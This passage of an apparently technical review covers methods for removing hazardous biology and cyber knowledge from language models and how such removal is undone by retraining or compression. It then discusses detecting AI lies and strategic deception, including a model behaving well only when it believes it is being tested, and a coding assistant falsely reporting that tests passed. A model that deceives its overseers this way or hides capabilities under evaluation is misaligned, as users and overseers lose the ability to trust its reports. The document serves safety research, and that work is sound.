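Scores can also be too high. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They made two stricter versions. One drops the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. For the other, which has 1,076 questions, the researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each answer when it is shown without the other options.

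Researchers who develop unlearning methods still use simple accuracy scores to measure forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions.

### How RMU works

The paper that introduced the benchmark also introduced a method for lowering the score, now known as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU fine-tunes a model on two sets of text, one about hazardous subjects and one of ordinary material such as Wikipedia articles. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its loss as

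L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = Σ ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖², over the tokens t of hazardous text

L_retain = Σ ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖², over the tokens t of ordinary text

(both averaged over the texts). Here h_new(t) is the activation at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h_old(t) is the activation at the same layer of an untouched copy. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, c sets how far to push along u, and α sets the weight given to the ordinary text.

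For example, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so that the target is (6, 8). A token of hazardous text with the activation (2, 5) has a forget loss of 4² + 3² = 25, which falls to zero if training moves the activation to the target. A token of ordinary text with the same initial activation has no loss if it stays there, and a loss of 25 if it moves to (6, 8). The total loss is therefore lowest when the model distinguishes hazardous text from ordinary text and changes only the activations of hazardous text. When the input is a hazardous question, the later layers receive a vector that has little to do with the question, so the model can't answer it.

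The table shows results for CUT, an earlier version of the method that used a calculated direction instead of a random one. Li and colleagues found this direction by subtracting the activations for a prompt such as "You are an expert at [hazardous subject]" from those for "You are a novice at [hazardous subject]".

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
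| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Scores on the hazardous subjects fell almost to chance, while the general exam lost 1.5 and 3.9 points.

### Which state unlearning produces

RMU's loss constrains activations at one layer but does not require the weights to lose any information. Li and colleagues found that updating only that layer and the two before it was enough, so a fact stored in other layers could remain there.

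They did offer evidence that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge. Linear probes at every layer picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for wording that would make the model answer also failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. But the search covered only one question from each of two subjects. CUT also works by scrambling the activations that the probes read, so the probes would probably fail even if the weights still held every fact.

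Deeb and Roger tested the weights themselves, much as Guo and colleagues did with their athletes, by retraining the model on some of the supposedly removed facts and checking whether others came back. They chose facts that nobody could infer from one another, so the weights must have held any that returned. Deeb and Roger applied the test to RMU and two other methods, mostly on Llama 3 8B, using the dates of historical events, general exam questions and a selection of WMDP questions. They measured

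recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the test / accuracy of the original model after the same treatment

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods, but on four-option questions, guessing alone gives a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scored 70%, for example, guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is much closer to the original score than to guessing.

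As a control, the researchers gave the same treatment to a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on them, so a model learns little about the tested facts from the test itself. Even when the researchers applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material they wanted to keep fell to 25%, the model still recovered much of what it was supposed to forget.

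On this evidence, these methods mostly suppress knowledge. The test can show that a method hid a fact, but a failure to recover the fact doesn't prove that the method removed it, since it might hide each fact in a different place. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it is of little use for studying a general skill such as programming.

When Deeb and Roger trained a model on the invented birthdays and then used unlearning methods to remove them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Newly added facts therefore seem easier to erase than facts from the original training, so an unlearning method that passes a test on added facts may fail on facts the model learned originally.

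*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning in models that work as agents with access to tools. The researchers planted invented personal details, such as a date of birth, and counted a secret as leaked if it appeared anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning and its requests to tools. When the secret was in the model's weights, none of the twenty published methods tested could be shown to remove it. Some left it easy to obtain with a direct question, and some left the agent unable to work. One method that trains the model to refuse withstood the extraction attempts, but the researchers couldn't verify that the information was gone. The test used personal details, but it is just as hard to tell whether a model has lost hazardous scientific knowledge or is only refusing to reveal it.

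### Unlearning and ordinary compression

Unlearning can also weaken without anyone trying to undo it. Developers often compress a model before release by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits of storage instead of the usual 16. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that this compression partly reversed the effects of the unlearning methods that had achieved meaningful forgetting.

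Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes each weight. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest gap between neighbouring levels is about 0.00084. Unlearning spreads its changes over billions of weights, and they estimate a change of about 0.000002 per weight for a method that updates all of them. Most weights therefore round to the same level as before the unlearning. Across the methods they tested, the typical change was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap.

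Compression only partly restored the removed knowledge. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 6 to 7 percentage points according to the paper's introduction, and by up to 5 according to its abstract. The paper also cites an earlier study that reported recovery of up to 83%. The methods that kept their effect after compression were mostly those that had barely changed the model. The paper does not list RMU among the methods tested, so it leaves open how RMU behaves under compression. It also argues for its own method, which forces each change to be large enough to survive the rounding. Still, it takes little effort to test the compressed model that users will receive, and developers should do so.

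### Looking inside for suppressed knowledge

Testing only a model's answers can't show whether it has lost a fact or is withholding it. Examining its internals can, at least when the result is positive. If a probe with proper controls reads the right answers from the activations of a model that answers at chance, the knowledge is still there. Chan and colleagues cite 2026 work in which hazardous information remained detectable in a model's internals even though output tests suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

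Sadhu and colleagues propose a measure of whether the route to the answer still exists. They estimate how much each connection in the network contributes to the answers before and after unlearning, and calculate

D = Σ |score before − score after| / Σ |score before|

over the connections that mattered before. Suppose three connections had scores of 5, 3 and 2. If the model now refuses to answer but the scores haven't changed, D is 0, and the route is intact. If the scores have dropped to 1, 0 and 1, D is (4 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.8, and most of the route is gone.

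This is worth measuring, but general damage to the model can also produce a high value. With the paper's own method, editing the parts that its analysis had selected gave a D of 1.143, and editing randomly chosen parts of the same size gave 0.743, so much of the effect doesn't depend on finding the right place. The doubts about localization from the section on where facts are stored also apply here, because a model may have a second route to the knowledge that the analysis missed.

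Failing to find knowledge inside a model is much less informative than finding it. Probes found little in models treated with RMU, but Deeb and Roger point out that other researchers extracted the information from such models through prompts alone. Chan and colleagues rightly recommend interpretability for checking whether knowledge is suppressed or removed, but not for certifying that a model lacks a capability. The most convincing evidence of suppression so far came from Deeb and Roger's test, which requires access to the weights but no understanding of how the model represents knowledge.

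### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is hard to do and hard to verify, so a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without.

Their filter had two stages. A keyword search let through every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then screened the rest, using an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught, 8.42% of the main training data.

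On the version of WMDP that hides the answer options, the filtered models scored at chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a method related to RMU that pushes activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Filtering caused no observed loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

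The difference was larger when the researchers trained the finished models further. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the excluded subjects, more than ten times as much as the defences that developers add after training. Circuit breaking, one of those defences, quickly lost its effect even with further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't change. A business that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

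This resistance is much better evidence of missing knowledge than a low score alone, and nobody had to locate or interpret anything to get it. But O'Brien and colleagues are careful about how far it goes:

- The models were small, had no chat training, and scored only about 50% on the standard biology questions even without filtering. A more capable model might infer some of what the filter left out.
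- Someone who can run a few hundred steps of training can probably run many thousands. The researchers expect that good training data would be the harder thing to obtain.
- A filtered model can still use information that a user or a search tool puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied information together.

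Filtering has been less durable elsewhere. Chan and colleagues describe a model of DNA sequences whose developers excluded certain viruses from its training data. But other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability through further training.

O'Brien's team tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about the excluded subjects, much as Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs. This gave no convincing improvement, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the model enough about the style of the subject to guess better, and that rewriting texts one at a time didn't produce a coherent set of false beliefs.

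The main practical obstacle to filtering is that it has to be done before training. It adds little expense for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but retraining a large existing model only to leave out some documents would be very expensive. Unlearning remains the option for existing models, even if it mostly suppresses dangerous knowledge rather than removing it.

### Facts and tendencies

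Filtering training data works less well for toxic language than for scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model can't supply it without them. A tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge, and a model may need to recognise rudeness to avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results for both toxic language and scientific knowledge.

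Atil and colleagues found a similar division in unlearning. They compared objectives on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An objective like RMU's, applied to toxic text, reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. They then trained a linear probe for toxicity at each of several layers, which gave a direction w_i for layer i, and used the loss

L_forget = Σ (h_i · w_i)², over the chosen layers i

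where h_i is the activation at the last token of a toxic text. The loss is zero when every activation is at right angles to the toxicity direction of its layer. This version reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%. It targets many layers because the probes' directions changed considerably through the network, so a single direction would have missed much of the signal.

One variant of RMU for unlearning dangerous knowledge keeps the random target but changes the loss so that only an activation's direction matters, not its length, and lets training adjust α. It was evaluated with a combined score that multiplies forgetting by the general ability that remains, with guessing counted as zero. The variant scored best on three models, but on Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.00, below the 0.29 for the model before any unlearning. Ordinary RMU raised the score on Mistral from 0.28 to 0.40 but left it unchanged on Llama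 and Qwen. Results vary so much between models of similar size that a method should not be trusted on a model where it hasn't been tested. The forgetting half of the score comes from WMDP accuracy, so even the best result could reflect suppression rather than removal.

### The same biology serves medicine

Any of these methods can take away knowledge that doctors, vaccine researchers and security engineers need. Chan and colleagues note that researchers used language models of proteins during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would evolve and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. A model that knew less about viruses would be less useful for this kind of work as well as for attacks.

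Benchmarks already show that removing dangerous knowledge can also weaken harmless knowledge of related subjects. CUT preserved Zephyr's score on college biology but greatly lowered its scores on introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not harm other subjects, but they measured harmless biology with high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genomics, which overlap too much with the hazardous questions. A medical user would be most likely to notice a loss in those two subjects.

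For closed models, access can depend on the user. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public a model with the dangerous knowledge unlearned and giving approved researchers the original. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company run one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users, since a filtered model can still use information it is given. Neither arrangement works once the weights are public, because the developer then has to release the same model to everyone.

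## Keeping dangerous knowledge in parts that can be taken out

Developers could more easily give the public and approved researchers different versions of a model if they could simply delete the weights that store dangerous knowledge. In an ordinary model, training determines where each fact is stored, so researchers have to search for it afterwards. Methods such as causal tracing may not show them which weights to change.

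The developer can instead choose in advance where the model will store dangerous knowledge. They set some weights aside, arrange the training so that the knowledge accumulates in them, and delete those weights at the end.

### Gradient routing

For each piece of text, the training software calculates a gradient g for every weight, which shows how a small change to that weight would affect the model's error. It then moves the weight θ a small step, scaled by η, in the direction that reduces the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a mask m that depends on the text. In simplified form,

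new θ = θ − η · m · g

Where m is 1, the weight learns as usual. Where m is 0, that text can't change it.

In one test, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, in layers 6 to 18, it could learn to predict the word "California" only through a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the words that lined up best with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had routed only "California" to it.

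To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to a model, route the unwanted text to them during training, and delete them afterwards. They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. When they labelled only some of the unwanted stories, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did. When they labelled all of them, filtering produced the model that was hardest to retrain. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when more text was routed.

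They then routed 20 words such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on hazardous biology text and by 1.939 on ordinary web text. After brief training on ordinary text to repair the model and retraining on two biology examples, the increases were 0.182 on the biology text and 0.032 on the web text. The deletion therefore removed some knowledge specific to virology, but it also did a lot of general damage, and retraining on two examples is a weak attempt to restore the knowledge.

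### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons. A classifier labels the text it is confident about as hazardous or harmless and leaves the rest unlabelled. The label determines which weights the text may change:

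| Text | How the model makes its prediction | Set-aside weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | With all its weights | Change | Stay fixed |
| Labelled harmless | With the set-aside weights at zero | Stay fixed | Change |
| Unlabelled | With all its weights | Change | Change |

After training, the developer permanently zeroes the set-aside weights. The rule for harmless text trains the model to work without them, so deleting them should do less damage.

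The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients as they pass backwards through chosen activations. This also alters the gradients of earlier weights, and it still lets hazardous text change the second matrix of each MLP layer. Shilov's team instead calculates every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before updating the weights.

### Why missed examples end up in the same place

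The classifiers used to filter training data make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier O'Brien's team used to filter hazardous biology could catch 98% of the relevant documents only if more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering offers no further protection when the classifier misses a document, because the model then learns from it.

With gradient masking, a hazardous document that the labelling missed is treated as unlabelled, so it can change any weight. The knowledge it adds still goes mostly into the set-aside part, an effect Cloud's team calls absorption. Neurons that have learned to respond to hazardous text are active on the missed text too, and more active neurons receive larger updates to their outgoing weights. The neurons that respond to hazardous text also already help predict the missed text, which leaves less error for the other weights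 to learn from.

As a simplified example, suppose a model should output 1 for some hazardous fact, and its output is f + r, where f comes from the set-aside weights and r from the others. Labelled examples have raised f to 0.9, and r is 0. An example that the labelling missed then trains both parts, but the remaining error is only 0.1. If f and r learn equally fast, they end at 0.95 and 0.05, so deleting the set-aside weights leaves an output of 0.05. In a model trained on filtered data, with no set-aside weights, the same missed example could eventually raise r to 1.

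Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories and measured

leakage = Spanish tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled, the masked model kept as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. With perfect labels, filtering removed Spanish as well as masking did. Masking also slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the masked model finished training about as good at English as the filtered model was 80% of the way through.

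The evidence for the explanation is less complete. Without any masks, Spanish text changed the set-aside weights much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But the two languages changed the other weights by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that the direction of those changes matters as well as their size.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia and targeted biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, so the labeling errors occurred naturally. Shilov and colleagues compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

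The middle columns of the table show how much less computation an ordinary training run would need to do equally well on each subject. A high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else. The last column shows how much biology text it took to retrain each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects | Biology tokens to recover |
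|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 6% | 92 million |
| RMU | not given | not given | not given | 13 million |

Retraining took about seven times as long to undo masking as to undo RMU, but strict filtering held up equally well and weak filtering almost as well. Some of masking's effect may also be shallow. Compared with filtered models that were equally good at general subjects, the masked model regained biology knowledge faster at first, and it reached the unfiltered model's level at about the same time as the weakly filtered one.

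Masking offers a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than strict filtering did. Weak filtering kept even more, and by these figures it was only slightly less effective at removing biology. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical in such a case, but warn that a frontier model could learn from very few missed documents.

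Masking needs 6% more computation to match an unfiltered model on general subjects. The gap from a filtered model is wider, because the computation that would have gone to the removed text is used to train that model on other text.

The model before deletion could in principle serve trusted users, but with the standard settings it was hardly worth keeping, because it performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model after 15% of the training. Looser masking raised this figure to 70% but made the later removal less effective.

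### Several removable parts in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model for this kind of selective access. Each MLP layer has a large core and several small modules, and its output is

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

where h is the incoming vector and each m is 1 or 0, depending on whether the user may have that module. In an 800-million-parameter model, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text on virology always updated the virology module and updated the core half the time.

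One training run gave about the same results as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the computation. A simpler method did about as well when the labels were complete. It trains the core on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. The modular design did better when a user had access to several subjects at once. It also did better when half the labels were missing: the model without the relevant modules was then as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while a filtered model was as good as one 85% of the way through. The 60% figure is high partly because much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English.

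### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to get a similar separation in a finished model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the K experts with the highest scores process it:

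output = Σ g_i · E_i(x), over the K chosen experts

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight that the router gives it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, has 256 experts in each of 40 layers and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on. Experts are convenient to remove because the router can send tokens to others instead.

1. Find the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Copy eight of them in each layer as new experts, and weaken the originals.
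2. Continue training. Among the experts, hazardous text may change only the new ones. General text may use and change only the original ones. Extra loss terms push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
3. Delete the new experts, and apply RMU to suppress what remains.
4. For instruction training, put the new experts back, train the whole model, and delete them again before release.

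The table shows the results for biology on Qwen3.5. Guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| RMU alone on the original | 41.6% | 81.8% |
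| *After 250 million tokens of instruction training* | | |
| RMU alone, then trained | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then trained | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Trained with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Putting the new experts back restored almost the whole score, so they clearly hold much of what the model needs to answer. But deleting them accounted for only 20 of the 51 points lost, and RMU accounted for the other 31. Instruction training on the public version then brought the score back to 63.0%, almost exactly its level before RMU. The researchers had taken life-science material out of the training data, so the model is unlikely to have relearned the answers, and most of what RMU hid was probably still in the other weights.

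Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, which was lower than any usable competing method achieved after the same training. That figure is relevant to a developer who does the instruction training before release. Someone who downloads the public model can't put the deleted experts back during further training, so 63.0% is a better guide to what they would get. The corresponding figure was 64.6% for a second model, Intern-S2, and 55.7% for Gemma 4. REX therefore removes part of the knowledge and suppresses another part.

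### Features and directions found after training

Other methods also search a finished model, but for features or directions instead of whole layers. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) looked for biology features in two small Gemma models. Changing a single feature made the model fail some of the hazardous questions, with few side effects outside biology. Setting features to zero was not enough; the values had to be negative. Changing several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without these changes.

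Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, make the change permanent. They count how many tokens activate each feature in hazardous text and in related harmless text, and keep the features with the largest difference. From these they select the features whose total activity is also much higher on the hazardous text:

ratio = total activity on hazardous text / total activity on harmless text

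Fine-tuning then teaches the model to keep those features quiet on hazardous text while leaving its activations on harmless text as they were.

On Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered the hazardous biology score from 68.3% to 30.9%, and RMU lowered it to 34.5%. The score on high-school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, RMU lowered the hazardous score slightly more, but CRISP again preserved ordinary biology better. Selecting features therefore seems to reduce the harm to related knowledge. Like other WMDP scores, the hazardous biology scores don't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

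Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts from what the developer wants to keep. The method pairs hazardous requests with harmless ones from the same field, such as writing an exploit and checking a security patch. It records the model's activations on the harmless requests and finds the few directions V that account for 95% of their strength. Every change ΔW to the weights then has to pass through a projection that ignores those directions:

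P = I − VVᵀ, and the new weights are W + ΔW · P

AlphaEdit protects stored facts with similar algebra. For example, suppose harmless activations lie along (1, 0) and a hazardous request has the activation (0.8, 0.6). The projection turns the harmless activations into (0, 0), so the change can't affect them, and the hazardous one into (0, 0.6), so the change can still affect it. If the hazardous request also had the activation (1, 0), no permitted change could affect it.

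In the layers that the method edits, the harmless directions took up 8% of the available dimensions on average. That leaves plenty of room for hazardous knowledge in the other dimensions, but doesn't show that it lies there. The share of hazardous requests that the model complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma 3 4B. Neither model lost accuracy on the matched harmless requests. A second variant, which edits the weights in one step without training, lowered Gemma's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%. Ronchetti also reports that the edited models resisted 100 steps of retraining, but compliance can also fall when knowledge is suppressed rather than removed.

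### Whether hazardous and useful knowledge can be separated

Every method here assumes that hazardous knowledge differs from useful knowledge in a way that training or editing can exploit. Spanish stories are easy to separate from English ones, and biology is fairly easy to separate from the rest of Wikipedia. Whether the virology of an attack can be separated from the virology of a vaccine is much less clear. Ronchetti notes that the two share vocabulary and much of their representation in the early and middle layers. If both depend on the same fact, removing it from the weights removes it for both uses.

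Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm overlapping abilities, and claim only that routing could make this trade-off less severe. They also warn that a developer who removes only text about weapons may leave enough general biology for the model to work out what was removed.

REX shows the trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping related harmless knowledge. On Intern-S2, RMU alone left the score on MMLU's biology and health subjects at 85.8%. The full method removed more hazardous knowledge, but that score dropped to 68.2%. The two methods' scores on all other subjects were within a point of each other. Gradient masking similarly reduced performance in medicine and chemistry. CRISP did better on harmless biology, but it was tested on high-school and college questions, which are further from the hazardous material than virology is. Ronchetti's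 matched requests are a harder test. The method tested on them preserved harmless use, but it removed little hazardous knowledge from Gemma.

So the evidence is stronger for separating a whole subject from the others than for separating harmful from harmless knowledge within it. Separating whole subjects is still useful to a developer who is willing to withhold virology from the public and give it to approved laboratories, but it doesn't help a member of the public with a legitimate question about viruses.

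### What small models leave open

The Wikipedia model was too small for meaningful scores on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well it predicted biology text, which doesn't directly show whether a model could help with an attack. Biology made up more of the training text than hazardous material probably would in practice. With less hazardous text to train on, the set-aside part might not absorb missed examples as well.

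Removal seems to work better in larger models, though the evidence is limited. Leakage in the Spanish experiment fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that, without the relevant modules, larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects. They think this is because larger models gain more from specialised text, which general text can't replace. But they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They also retrained every model on the same small amount of text, about half a million tokens. That is a much smaller share of a large model's original training data than of a small one's, which could explain part of the larger models' apparent resistance to retraining.

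Shilov and colleagues expect that a masked model, like a filtered one, could still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction training would strengthen or erode the separation. The REX results are a reason to check, because ordinary instruction training brought back much of the hazardous knowledge in the much larger models tested there.

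## Output that contradicts what the model represents

A model that still has hazardous knowledge after unlearning might output that it knows nothing about the subject. Many researchers would call that statement a lie if the model represents it as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, although ordinary usage usually does. But the model must represent the statement as false when making it, not only in some other conversation.

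Suppose a coding assistant runs a program's tests and some fail. The table compares a lie about the results with four things that resemble a lie.

| Case | What the model represents | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Some tests failed | "All the tests passed" |
| Error | All the tests passed, because it misread the results | "All the tests passed" |
| Role-play | Some tests failed | A story, at the user's request, in which an engineer says "All the tests passed" |
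| Flattery | Some tests failed | "Yes, your code works", to a user who is proud of it |
| Misleading truth | Some tests failed | "I ran all the tests", when the user asks whether the code is ready |

The lie and the error have the same wording, so the user can't tell them apart without evidence of what the model represents. Flattery counts as a lie if the model still represents the tests as failing, but as an error if the user's confidence has changed that representation. Role-play is harder to classify, and researchers disagree about whether a lie detector should flag it.

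In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They set flattery aside because developers can measure it with ordinary tests and train against it. Ordinary tests could miss strategic deception, because a model might behave well whenever it represents that it is being tested. This is the main reason for wanting a detector that reads the model's internals.

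### The argument for internal lie detection

The argument has four premises:

1. The model represents the claim in question as true or false.
2. Researchers can read that representation.
3. The reading tracks the model's own view, and not something that usually goes with it, such as what most people say.
4. The reading still tracks the model's view in new situations, including those where the model has a reason to lie.

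If all four hold, a detector can compare the reading with the output and flag any conflict, even when nobody knows the answer to the question. The work on hidden knowledge gives some evidence that models represent simple facts in a readable form. Most of the dispute is about correlates and new situations.

Researchers have built truth probes, which estimate whether the model represents a statement as true, and deception probes, which test for signs that the model is being dishonest, whatever the statement is about.

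### Finding a truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe to detect what a model represents as true, without labeling any statements as true or false. Such a method would be useful for questions that people can't answer reliably. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

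1. Write each yes/no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activation for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word comes last.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the version is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The loss, averaged over the questions, is

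L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do that by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. After training, the probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. In the first example, the average is 0.85.

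Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for any general preference for one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector would need to stay accurate in this way when the output gets worse. However, this is a single case, and the model was probably imitating the earlier answers rather than deceiving anyone.

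Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS finds two groups of statements without determining which group is the true one, and more data wouldn't fix this. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. More seriously, the loss is just as low for any other property that exactly one of the two answers has, such as "most people would give this answer" or "the person in this text would give this answer". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that the second step, subtracting the averages, removes the most prominent difference between the two versions (the word at the end), but that the next most prominent difference may not be truth either.

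### Truth directions and the problem of negation

Finding a candidate direction is easier with labels. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found one by comparing the average activations for simple true and false statements, such as where cities are located. They concluded from visualisations, probes and interventions that large enough language models represent the truth of such statements along a line.

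*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way a text predictor could learn to separate true statements from false ones, using a transformer with a single layer. In the training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones, so working out whether a text had been true so far helped to predict the rest. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. A direction that arises this way would indicate whether the model is processing a mostly true or mostly false text. In a text full of falsehoods, that could differ from what the model has learned about a particular claim.

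Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and an earlier probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. The experiments, summarised in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, used a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. In the best-known failure, probes trained on statements without "not" did badly on statements with it.

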